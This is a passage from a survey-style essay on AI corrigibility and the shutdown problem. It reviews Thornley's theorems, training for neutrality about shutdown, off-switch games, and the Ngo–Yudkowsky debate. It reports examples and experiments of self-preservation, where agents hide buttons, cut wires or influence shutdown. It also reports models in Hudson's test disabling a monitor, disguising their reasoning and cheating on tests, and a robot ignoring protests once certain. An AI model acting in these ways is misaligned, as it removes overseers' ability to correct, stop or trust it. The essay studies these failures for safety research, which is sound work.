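Wentworth also objected that real agents rarely know which trades will come up. Thornley answered that an agent can assign probabilities to future offers and treat each choice now as a lottery over what it would do later. Wentworth's other objection was that Thornley's rule gradually completes an agent's preferences. After Mina gives up A+ for B, for example, she refuses to swap B for A, just as she would if she preferred B. Thornley conceded this but said the preferences would become complete only after a very wide range of choices, which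 might take a long time or never happen.

A related problem seems more serious for shutdown. MIRI's argument that agents have a reason to keep their goals doesn't extend to gaps. If Mina came to prefer the bicycle, she would choose bicycles, and she has no objection to that now. Thornley acknowledged that an agent might therefore not bother to keep the gaps that make it safe. He suggested training it to value its current pattern of preferences, but said he wouldn't want to rely on this. In 2025 he argued that money pumps give an agent no reason to close its gaps, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent may also have no reason to keep them.

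### The first shutdown theorem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proved a theorem about when an agent will interfere with its off switch. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thorstad lists six assumptions behind the result:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences are transitive.
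- It likes a lottery better when the better prize is more likely.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between prizes to which it is indifferent.
- It predicts its later choices and takes them into account.
- It doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tried to tamper with the button.

Given these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects after one.

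Suppose the house-painting robot prefers finishing the house to shutting down. It has a 70% chance of finishing if it leaves the shutdown button alone, 90% if it hides the button, and 10% if it pushes the button itself. Otherwise it is shut down. The robot prefers a higher chance of the better result and doesn't mind tampering with the button, so it hides it.

The theorem doesn't apply if the robot has no preference between the two results, but this is rare when its preferences are complete. When finishing and shutting down were both worth 10 points, the robot left its button alone, but it cut the wire once it found a spray gun. Thornley calls this a knife edge. If the robot instead had a preferential gap between finishing and shutting down, finding a spray gun need not make a difference.

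### What a request to stop changes

Thorstad objects that the theorem doesn't account for somebody asking the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting on a walk than leave it, but would rather drop it if Thorstad tells him to. The dog's preference when nobody has said anything doesn't determine what he will do when told to stop.

A request can change what an agent believes. Suppose the robot values finishing the house at 10, shutting down at 0, and burning the house down at −1,000. It thinks there is a 0.1% chance that its heater will start a fire. The expected utility of carrying on is

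(0.999 × 10) − (0.001 × 1,000) = 8.99.

The owner then shouts at it to stop. If the robot takes this as a sign that something is wrong and raises its estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth

(0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 1,000) = −40.5,

and it prefers to shut down.

A request to stop also changes what the agent would be doing if it carried on. An agent that cares about what people want may not mind hiding a shutdown button when nobody has asked it to stop, but it will mind hiding the button from someone who has just asked. The last of the six assumptions fails for such an agent.

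Both effects depend on the agent's goals. A robot that cares only about the number of painted walls may learn from the shout that the owner is about to press the button, and so hide the button faster. Thorstad accepts that someone could defend the theorem's relevance by assuming that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, but he objects that Thornley hasn't defended so strong an assumption. He argues that it may be hard to make an agent that always does what we want, but that this falls far short of showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

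Thorstad and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Thorstad asks whether the theorem shows that a catastrophe is likely, and he is right that it doesn't without further assumptions. Thornley wants a safeguard in case training goes wrong. Developers might reward the wrong behaviour, or reward the right behaviour and still teach the agent the wrong lesson. They can't yet check what an agent has learned, and it might start working against them partway through its training. It makes sense to want protection against these failures even if they are fairly unlikely.

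### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's proposal is to train agents to have what he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions from when an agent starts until it shuts down. Two trajectories have the same length if the agent shuts down after the same number of steps in both. An agent satisfies POST if

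- it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length;
- it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

For example, suppose an agent wants only to make paperclips. It prefers an hour in which it makes 50 to an hour in which it makes 40. But it chooses at random between an hour in which it makes 40 and two hours in which it makes a million. Unlike Mina's gap, which would close if someone filled the guitar case with banknotes, this agent's gap stays open however many paperclips the longer run would produce.

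In practice, an agent seldom knows when it will shut down, so its actions only make early or late shutdown more or less likely. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect the chance of being shut down at any moment.

Suppose the painting robot will shut down after either one hour or four, each with a 50% chance. It would paint two walls in one hour or eight in four. It could spend some time cutting the wire, which would raise the chance of running for four hours to 90%, but it would then paint only one wall in one hour or seven in four.

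| | Walls in the short run | Walls in the long run | Expected walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wire alone | 2 | 8 | (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 8) = 5 |
| Cut the wire | 1 | 7 | (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 7) = 6.4 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of walls cuts the wire. A neutral robot leaves the wire alone, because doing so gives two walls instead of one at the shorter length and eight instead of seven at the longer length.

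The reasoning is the same even if the robot wants something useless or harmful, which Thornley considers the main advantage of POST. Training an agent never to resist shutdown is hard because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying them. POST is defined in terms of the length of a run, which is much easier to measure. Thornley regards POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give agents the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

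POST does not fully solve corrigibility. Like the robot with utility indifference, a neutral agent has no reason to spend time repairing a loose shutdown button unless, among runs of the same length, it prefers those in which it keeps the button working.

### Training an agent to choose at random

Ordinary training tends to produce agents that always choose the same action in the same situation, because some fixed choice is always at least as good as a random one when the agent can tell exactly what situation it is in. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a reward that favors random choice by shrinking when the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length.

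They trained agents in gridworlds, which are small grids of squares where an agent collects coins. The agent plays the same grid many times but can't remember or observe how long its earlier runs were. In round i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the greatest total value of coins it could collect in a run of this length. The term (i − 1)/k is how often it would have chosen this length if it had spread its choices evenly.

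For example, let λ be 0.9, and suppose an agent with two possible lengths has chosen the long run in all four rounds so far, two more than an even split. If it collects all it can in the next round, its reward is 0.9² = 0.81 for another long run and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 for a short one. It would do best to alternate, but it can't remember what it did last time, so its best policy is to choose the length at random. Since the reward divides by m, a long run earns no extra reward for offering more coins, but the agent still has to collect as many as it can in the time it has.

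### Two scores and one grid

Thornley and his colleagues judge an agent's policy π by two scores. Let L be the length of the run and C the value of the coins collected.

Neutrality(π) = −Σ P(L = l | π) × log₂ P(L = l | π)

Usefulness(π) = Σ P(L = l | π) × E[C | π, L = l] / M(l)

Both sums run over the possible lengths l, and M(l) is the most that any policy can collect on average in a run of length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects.

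In one grid used by Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it moves onto a button that delays shutdown by one step. In two steps, the best it can do is collect a coin worth 2. In three, it can press the button and collect a coin worth 4. Leaving aside a discount for coins that take longer to reach, four possible policies score as follows:

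| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average value of coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the button, take the best coin | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Press it nine times in ten, take the best coin each time | 0.47 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Press it half the time, take the best coin each time | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Press it half the time, miss the coin in long runs | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The third policy is the target. It gets full marks on both scores, but collects less than the first policy.

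Thorstad regards this as a serious drawback. If the second coin were worth 1,000 instead of 4, the agent that always pressed the button would collect 1,000. The neutral agent would average (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 1,000) = 501, yet its usefulness would still be 1, and the loss grows without limit as the coin's value rises. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he doesn't pay. This argument ignores how not paying affects his chance of going to jail. Thorstad adds that we often want agents to prefer longer runs, because agents can do more good in them.

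Cullen and colleagues accept that the average number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They reply that an agent can get the highest average in this grid only by always delaying its shutdown, which is the behaviour they want to prevent. This is a good reply for the grid, where the button stands for resisting shutdown, but it doesn't show that the loss of usefulness would be small in real work.

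More broadly, Thornley replies that neutral agents needn't choose at random in deployment. When every available action leaves some chance of each run length, the agent takes whichever action does best across the lengths, as the painting robot did when it kept painting. Some drawback would probably remain, though. A delivery robot that didn't mind its battery running flat would have no reason of its own to detour to a charger. Its developers could train it to prefer runs in which it follows an instruction to recharge over runs of the same length in which it ignores one. Cullen and colleagues still have to test whether neutral agents are useful in the ordinary sense.

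### What happened in the experiments

In the 2024 experiment by Thornley and colleagues, simple agents learned to be both useful and neutral. Their policies were tables with a separate entry for each situation, so the experiment couldn't show whether what they learned would carry over to new grids. Cullen and colleagues used neural networks instead and tested them on grids they hadn't seen. They trained the networks with two standard methods, PPO and A2C, and compared the new reward with an ordinary reward for coins.

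With the new reward, the networks scored about 0.75 on neutrality and 0.74 on usefulness in the new grids. Networks trained on the ordinary reward scored close to 0 on neutrality. They were also less useful in the new grids, although they had done better in the training grids. The new reward raised usefulness by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

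They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written problems. Each problem offered two short runs and two long runs, with one good and one bad run of each length. A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports results on 500 problems about new kinds of task. Before training, Qwen gave the long runs a probability of 99.5% and Llama 78.9%. After training, the figures were 48.7% and 50.2%, and both models almost never chose a bad run.

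A harder test used 500 problems with the same structure as the painting robot's choice. In these problems, influencing shutdown raised the model's expected score but lowered its score for each possible length. Neither model had trained on problems of this kind.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
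| Problems where influencing shutdown was the most likely choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

These results support Thornley's prediction that training on simple choices between lengths also makes agents less willing to give something up to avoid shutdown. They are more reassuring when the model always gives its most likely answer, because it then almost never interferes. When answers are sampled according to their probabilities, Qwen still interferes in nearly a third of cases. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer in order to run for longer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

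The training also made Llama reluctant to influence shutdown in some control problems where doing so didn't lower the score for any length, or even improved it for each one. A neutral agent would have had no reason to avoid it there. Llama may therefore have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone", which isn't neutrality, though it might be safe. Qwen behaved much more as the theory predicts.

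None of these models had a real off switch to protect or a long project to lose. Cullen and colleagues plan to try the method on agents that use computers and websites. They also want to find out whether POST is easier to instil reliably than good goals, because if it isn't, it would be a poor safeguard against bad goals. One way to test more realistic agents is *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts a request to stop into a recording of an agent at work. The agent can check that the request is genuine before it decides whether to carry on.

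A reader of *Towards shutdownable agents* asked whether a neutral agent might create other agents that weren't neutral. The reply was that POST alone doesn't rule this out. An agent that copied itself would produce neutral copies, and making a capable non-neutral agent would probably require a new round of training, which people could watch for. A neutral agent also wouldn't give up anything to keep such an attempt secret just to avoid early shutdown. But it would make other agents if doing so helped it enough in runs of every length.

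## The view that a coherent agent can have correction as its goal

Thornley would make agents safe by leaving gaps in their preferences. Other researchers would instead change what the agent values, so that it prefers to accept correction. If they succeed, coherence need not be a threat, because a coherent agent would protect people's ability to correct it as stubbornly as it would any other goal. Their proposals, described below, go further than utility indifference, which removed the robot's reason to resist but gave it no reason to repair its button.

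### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the house-painting robot is thinking of painting the front door red. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner would love this, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, which would be worth −8. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot paints the door without asking, the expected value is

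(0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 8) = 2.8.

If it asks, and she knows her own taste, she will let it go ahead only if she would love the result. Asking is therefore worth

(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6.

The robot gains 3.2 by asking, which is exactly the expected loss that she prevents.

More generally, let U be the value of the action to her. If she always decides correctly, the robot's gain from letting her decide, compared with its next best option, is the smaller of two quantities:

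- P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], its gain over switching itself off;
- P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], its gain over acting at once.

In the example these are 6 and 3.2. Neither can be negative, so the robot never does worse by deferring to a rational person. It does strictly better whenever it thinks she might like the action and might dislike it, even if it is 99% sure she will like it.

The robot gains from leaving the switch exposed because it learns something from her decision. If the switch were instead triggered by lightning, which was equally likely to strike whatever colour the robot chose, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it exposed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. The argument relies on the robot maximising expected utility and doesn't require dropping any axiom.

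### What happens when the uncertainty runs out

People sometimes make the wrong decision, though. Suppose the owner does so with probability q, whether or not she would love a red door. If p is the chance that she would love it, asking is worth

(1 − q) × p × 10 − q × (1 − p) × 8.

The last column of this table gives the error rate above which the robot does better by not asking.

| Chance that she would love it | Value of acting at once | Value of asking if she never errs | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
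|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

As the robot learns more about the person's preferences, it tolerates fewer mistakes from her before it stops deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty about her preferences should let her decide only if she is perfectly rational. Refusing to defer sometimes seems right. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

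The same reasoning leads to the problem MIRI calls fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned all it expects to learn, it no longer has a reason to defer. If it has learned the owner's taste correctly, this may do little harm. But if it once saw her admire a red car and became certain that she loves red doors, it will treat her protests as mistakes, and she won't be able to correct it when she needs to.

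The robot might also stop deferring before it knows her taste. In the off-switch game, it can learn about her taste only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, study that source, and then decide for itself. For example, it could cut the switch's wire and look through her holiday photographs.

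Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The problem is worse if asking lowers the payoff even slightly. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a robot with no uncertainty then never asks, even when the person is always right. In the last row of the table, asking and acting are both worth 10, so even a slight reduction in the value of asking makes the robot act without asking.

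### Different information and doubtful learning

When a robot and a person know different things, the robot may have a reason not to ask the person, even one who is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The assistant can see whether the code is for the old or the new version of the user's operating system, but only the user knows which version she has. If she has the old version, running code for that version is worth 3 points to her, while running code for the new version crashes the computer and loses her 5 points.

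If the assistant always asks, a user with the old version faces an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 5. She refuses, and misses out on old code that would have worked. If old code does little harm on the new version, the assistant does best by asking only about new code and running old code without asking. She then knows that any code it asks about is new, and can answer correctly. The assistant is still trying to help her, but she no longer decides whether it runs old code.

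*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

The first objection is that an incoherent agent could be harder to correct than a coherent one, which reverses the usual worry. Free information is always worth having for an agent that maximises expected utility and expects to revise its beliefs by the rules of probability, but an agent that violates the independence axiom may sometimes prefer to stay ignorant. Benavoli and colleagues accept that an agent might revise its beliefs in some other way, or ignore what people tell it, and regard this as an open problem.

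The second objection applies to coherent agents too. If the painting robot starts out certain that the owner judges doors only by how long the paint lasts, it won't learn from any of her answers that she hates red.

The off-switch game also assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the person. Hudson (2026) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that giving an agent that aim is a difficult open problem.

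### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would avoid this problem by making corrigibility the agent's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an agent whose overriding aim is to help a designated person or group, the principal, understand, guide and correct it. It would keep itself running only because the principal might need it, and would shut down when told to. Such an agent could satisfy all four axioms.

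The examples they have written for training show how narrow the goal is. If the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and it donates the unexpired cans to a food bank, it has failed, because it is pursuing something besides the principal's control. If the agent finds the refrigerator door open, it should close the door and tell the principal, because the principal can easily warm the food up later but can't make spoiled food fresh again.

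Harms hopes that developers could repair an agent that is almost corrigible. An agent with slightly wrong human values has a reason to protect them, but one that is slightly short of corrigible may still let developers fix the rest. For example, an agent might accept every correction except limits on how much electricity it uses. If it also lets the principal remove that exception, its remaining flaw disappears. Potham and Harms call this an "attractor basin", because an agent that starts near corrigibility would move closer to it. They also expect corrigibility to be easier to learn than human values because it is a simpler idea.

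Whether developers can repair a nearly corrigible agent depends on what they got wrong. An agent that has learned to value looking corrigible has a reason to hide its flaws from the people who could fix them. An agent that has misunderstood who its principal is will accept corrections from the wrong person. Both mistakes damage the process that is supposed to correct them. MIRI has a similar worry, that training would produce only a rough substitute for corrigibility. Potham and Harms present the attractor as a hypothesis and propose testing it on language models of different sizes, so the case for it is still theoretical.

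An agent that only wants to be corrigible will also obey a bad principal. In another training example, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and refusing counts as a failure. Potham and Harms suggest certifying principals and adding technical limits that apply whatever the principal says. If the agent valued those limits, corrigibility would no longer be its only goal, so the limits would probably have to come from outside the agent.

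### Preferences about how things happen

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has argued that a coherent agent's preferences don't have to be only about distant outcomes. An agent can want a factory to be built and also want people to remain in control during construction. It might reject a faster plan because the plan involves deceiving its supervisors, even if the finished factory would be identical. Wanting people to remain in control throughout is as coherent as Ngo's musician wanting to play a whole song.

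It also avoids part of Turner's dilemma, which was about agents that care only about the final state. But the agent still needs the right preference about control. If it only wants people to press "approve" at every stage, it can manipulate them into doing so.

People disagree about whether this answers Yudkowsky or misreads him. If he meant that coherence forces an agent to care only about final states, Byrnes is right, because the axioms allow an outcome to be a whole history. But Yudkowsky may have meant that a system needs to care a good deal about some distant result to solve very hard problems. While searching for ways to reach that result, the system would then find any gap between what it understands by "people remain in control" and what people mean by it.

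The second reading fits MIRI's later argument better, because that argument is about agents finding clever ways around restrictions. On this reading, Byrnes has shown that an agent can have this combination of preferences, and the disagreement is about whether developers could instil it and whether it would survive a powerful search for plans.

### Five ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts with an impossibility result about an agent that maximises the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent earns nothing after it shuts down. It can rewire its reward signal to give a constant amount more than twice as large as any reward it could otherwise get. Some states that people would consider catastrophic still earn it a positive reward.

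Suppose honest work earns at most 1 point per step, rewiring earns 3, and each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. Honest work is then worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, rewiring is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and shutting down is worth 0. The agent rewires itself if it can, and otherwise prefers working to shutting down. It will also pass through a catastrophic state if a large enough reward follows. Nayebi concludes that no single stream of rewards can satisfy all the requirements for corrigibility in every environment of this kind.

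The result depends on how the agent judges the future in which it has rewired itself. Nayebi's agent judges that future by the numbers it will receive. An agent that judged it by its present goals would have no reason to rewire itself, although it might still resist shutdown.

Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five objectives, in this order:

1. wait for a person's approval before acting;
2. keep the off switch working;
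3. tell the truth;
4. avoid effects that are hard to reverse;
5. do the task.

Each objective has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the others. Suppose the weights are 7 for waiting, 5 for the switch, 4 for truth, 3 for reversibility and 1 for the task. The scores for waiting, truth and the task run from −1 to 1, and those for the switch and reversibility run from −1 to 0. If the agent acts without approval, its weighted score for waiting falls from 7 to −7, a loss of 14. The most it could gain in return is 13 (8 for truth, 3 for reversibility and 2 for the task), so it waits.

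Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, with suitable weights, an agent following the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects, and then does the task as well as it can. This holds whatever the agent and the person know, and even if the person often makes mistakes. The agent therefore keeps deferring even when it is no longer uncertain, and would ask about the old code as well as the new.

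Nayebi doesn't have to drop any axiom, because the five scores add up to a single number and all the weights are finite. The agent avoids the impossibility result because its new total score rewards different things, and because it can't change its rewards in the one-round game. It waits because its designers have made waiting worth more than anything it could gain by not waiting. The proof shows that such values are consistent and would have the intended effect, but developers would still have to train a system to adopt them.

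An agent that waits for approval also protects people only if they pay attention. In one of Nayebi's examples, a fully corrigible agent proposes only harmful actions, and a careless person approves them all. To prove that people benefit on balance, Nayebi assumes that the person switches the agent off whenever she expects letting it act to be worse than switching it off, and that switching it off is not harmful on average.

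For agents that act over many rounds, Nayebi proves that failure is unlikely if the errors in what the agent has learned and in how it plans are small enough. The proof requires the safety margins between the weights to be larger than anything the agent might gain later. If each step's reward counts for at least half as much as the one before, increasing the weight on waiting isn't enough, and Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. At exactly half, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one, so without caps the proof covers only agents that care very little about the future, which are not the ones people worry about most.

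### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson has a method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The designer first gives the agent the ability to refuse any change to its goals, including shutdown, without penalty, so the agent has no reason to spend resources on other ways of preventing changes. The designer then gives it a new goal. This goal values each action at what it would have been worth under the original goal if the agent had refused all changes, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts them.

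Take the painting robot that earns 10 for finishing the house, faces a 30% chance that the owner will press its button, and can cut the wire at a cost of 1. If the bonus is 0.1, its options are worth the following:

| | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the wire alone and ignore the button | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the wire alone and obey the button | 7 | 10.1 |
| Cut the wire and ignore the button | 9 | 9 |
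| Cut the wire and be willing to obey | 9 | 9.1 |

With the new goal, the robot leaves the wire alone and obeys. It gets its whole reward at the moment it chooses, so a later change to its goals can't reduce that reward. It can still carry out long projects, because the reward for each step includes a prediction of what that step would eventually achieve.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until someone requests a change, the agent serves the original goal as well as it would have before. The proof assumes that the original goal places no intrinsic value on which goals the agent has, and that the agent's actions have the same effects whatever its goals are. The agent can still satisfy all the axioms, but it becomes short-sighted.

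Another of Hudson's theorems is relevant to Byrnes's point. It shows that if an agent has a wide enough choice of actions, and the possibility of being interrupted partway through an action doesn't change what it chooses, then its goal must reward actions and not their results. The reward for an action can still reflect its predicted results, as it does here.

The method discourages preventing correction only when doing so has a downside for the agent. If cutting the wire had no downside, the robot would be indifferent between cutting it and leaving it intact. Hudson therefore advises designers to ensure that disrupting the channel for corrections always has some downside for the agent. The agent could also do serious damage before anyone asked it to stop. Another version of the method covers agents that create other agents, but it assumes that the designer knows which actions would create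 an incorrigible one.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in a prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When their goal was just to pass and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time, compared with 1% under the new goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, because the new goal still gave them a reason to pass. The experiment shows that models can follow such a goal when prompted to, but not that training would make them adopt it.

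### Putting shutdown above every task

Benavoli and colleagues do give up axioms, starting with completeness. In their version of the off-switch game, the robot learns a person's preferences from a list of her choices. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had examined how the person's irrationality affects the robot. Benavoli and colleagues object that that paper treated an irrational person as someone who picks the worse option, and they instead consider a person who sometimes confuses options of similar value.

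Suppose the owner cares about both the cost and the beauty of her front door, and can't rank a cheap plain one against an expensive handsome one. If she has to choose on a questionnaire, she may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The robot will take this for a mistake, and if it is certain what she wants, it will stop deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she can leave the two doors unranked, deferring to her is never a dominated choice, provided she is otherwise rational. They point out that developers usually train language models on forced choices, which hide such gaps in people's preferences. Thornley wants gaps in the agent's preferences about how long it runs, whereas the robot here has gaps because it is trying to satisfy a person whose preferences have them.

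They also give up continuity for the sake of shutdown. Suppose a robot gets 100 points for following the owner's instruction about shutdown and 10 for each task it finishes. If disobeying would let it finish eleven more tasks, it disobeys. A larger bonus only raises the number of extra tasks needed to make it disobey. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every obedient plan would be worth infinity, and the robot would have no reason to prefer painting the house well to painting it badly.

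Their solution is to have the robot rank plans by obedience first and consider the task only to break ties. They prove that a robot with this ranking neither blocks a shutdown that its owner has ordered nor causes one that she hasn't. They assume that the robot knows what she ordered and that how much obedience matters doesn't depend on the task. They would build this ranking in because a robot might not learn it from examples. For instance, if the examples don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the robot may learn that she always wants one or never does.

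Without continuity, no amount of painting can make up for even a tiny extra risk of disobedience. This is reassuring in a safeguard, but it causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for what happens after it. But almost anything a robot does could slightly change the chance that its off switch will fail. If the robot counted such small differences, two plans would hardly ever tie on obedience, and it would almost never consider the task.

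Their model also leaves out time. They acknowledge that an agent with long-term aims might accept a worse outcome now so that it can manipulate the button later.

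## The view that a mind of limited coherence could do a bounded task safely

Proposals for corrigible agents start with a capable agent and try to make it accept correction. Some researchers hope instead to build a system that is extremely good at a bounded task but isn't much of an agent. For example, a system that could only prove theorems might never consider its off switch. Ngo defended a version of this idea in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, who doubted that training would produce such a system and doubted even more that it could do anything important.

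### Understanding without agency

Ngo said that a system trained mainly to make predictions would by default lack much of the mental machinery that people use to pursue goals. It might understand the world far better than we do and still be less agentic. He pointed to GPT-3, which could handle a range of reasoning tasks without seeming to pursue any goal. He would have been much less optimistic if developers had needed to train language models to act in complicated simulated worlds before they could teach them to reason.

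In people, understanding the world and gaining power over it go together, but Ngo thought this might be an accident of how we evolved. He argued that natural selection did a great deal to make human brains good at competing with other people and very little to make them good at science. So it should be easier to build an AI that equals Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said people will overestimate the gap until they understand what the two skills have in common. Ngo answered that people can also underestimate it, because they tend to lump together abilities they don't understand. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any creature that can see can also hear.

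In Ngo's most specific example, developers train a system to run scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It becomes very good at understanding the data and finding patterns. But its training never rewarded long-term memory, so when it runs for a week or a month, it forgets what it is doing, as GPT-3 did in long texts. Ngo thought that running a company requires long-term memory, motivation and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, while mathematics depends more on recognising patterns. If he is right, a system could be excellent at laboratory work and still be very bad at carrying out a conspiracy.

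He expected the same of self-awareness. A system might solve scientific problems without knowing that it is an AI or that people are training it. It would learn much less about its place in the world from particle collider data than from a camera on its body.

### Whether the limits would hold

Yudkowsky challenges this hope with the example of red and blue cars, which take the same skills to drive. Developers might teach a system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them, so the developers would be relying on its refusal. Similarly, a system that can work out how to make a chemical reaction go as planned has skills it could use against the chemists.

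The comparison to red and blue cars makes the conclusion look easier to reach than it is, because the cars differ only in their paint, while chemistry and manipulation have less in common. Ngo suggested comparing the reward a system would gain in training from starting to model people with the reward it would gain from getting better at engineering. If engineering brings much more reward, training should mostly improve the system's engineering. Yudkowsky replied that humans can do nuclear engineering even though evolution never selected for it.

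He also doubted that a limit on memory would hold. He mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. He wouldn't have been surprised by another factor of ten, while Ngo would have been a little surprised. In Ngo's example, even the first tenfold increase would let a system trained on three-day experiments keep going for a month, which is when Ngo supposed it would lose track of what it was doing. But handling longer text isn't the same as pursuing an aim for longer, so the evidence is only suggestive.

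A system can also get past a limit on memory if something it sees today depends on what it did yesterday. For example, an agent that forgets everything overnight could pick up an old plan from its own notes in the laboratory's records. Yudkowsky still thought it sensible to restrict how much of the past a system can consider, and to raise the limit slowly and only as far as the task requires. But he didn't think these precautions would make the system safe.

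Ngo suggested making his planner for hypothetical problems safer when someone gave it a real one by training it to give only short, general descriptions, which would leave less room for manipulating the people who carry out the plan. Yudkowsky said he could easily write a perfectly safe program that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!" In his view, the danger comes from how hard the system has to work to find the plan. People could have found a short plan themselves if it was easy to find. To find a harder one, the system must have understood many complicated things about the world, and its plan could go badly wrong if its aim was slightly off.

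This reply understates the value of being able to read the plan. In a later conversation in the same series, Shah pointed out that a plan carried out by people can lead to extinction only if it is complicated enough that they don't see where it is going. Yudkowsky replied that instructions for building microscopic machines might run to megabytes and tell tiny manipulators where to put trillions of atoms, and that nobody could check what all of them were for. So Shah's safeguard works for something like a plan to reorganise a hospital, but much less well for the technology Yudkowsky had in mind.

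### Whether a safe system would be useful

Yudkowsky kept asking what anyone would do with a system weakened in these ways. If a rock could save the world, he told Ngo, "I can build you a very safe rock". He expected that, at best, only a few groups would have artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, for between three months and two years. After that, too many groups would have it, and one of them would make it more powerful until it destroyed the world. To prevent this, one of the early groups would have to use its system for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop the others. His standard example was building microscopic machines that melt the specialised chips used for AI, although he said he had an easier act in mind.

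Ngo suggested using AI to advance alignment research, the study of how to give AI systems the aims we intend. Yudkowsky thought this even more dangerous than designing microscopic machines, because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo also suggested monitoring AI projects so closely that the United States and China could work together without fear of cheating, or finding arguments that would persuade world leaders to slow down. Yudkowsky said countries would never accept monitoring strict enough to work, and a system able to produce such arguments would have to be superhumanly good at manipulation.

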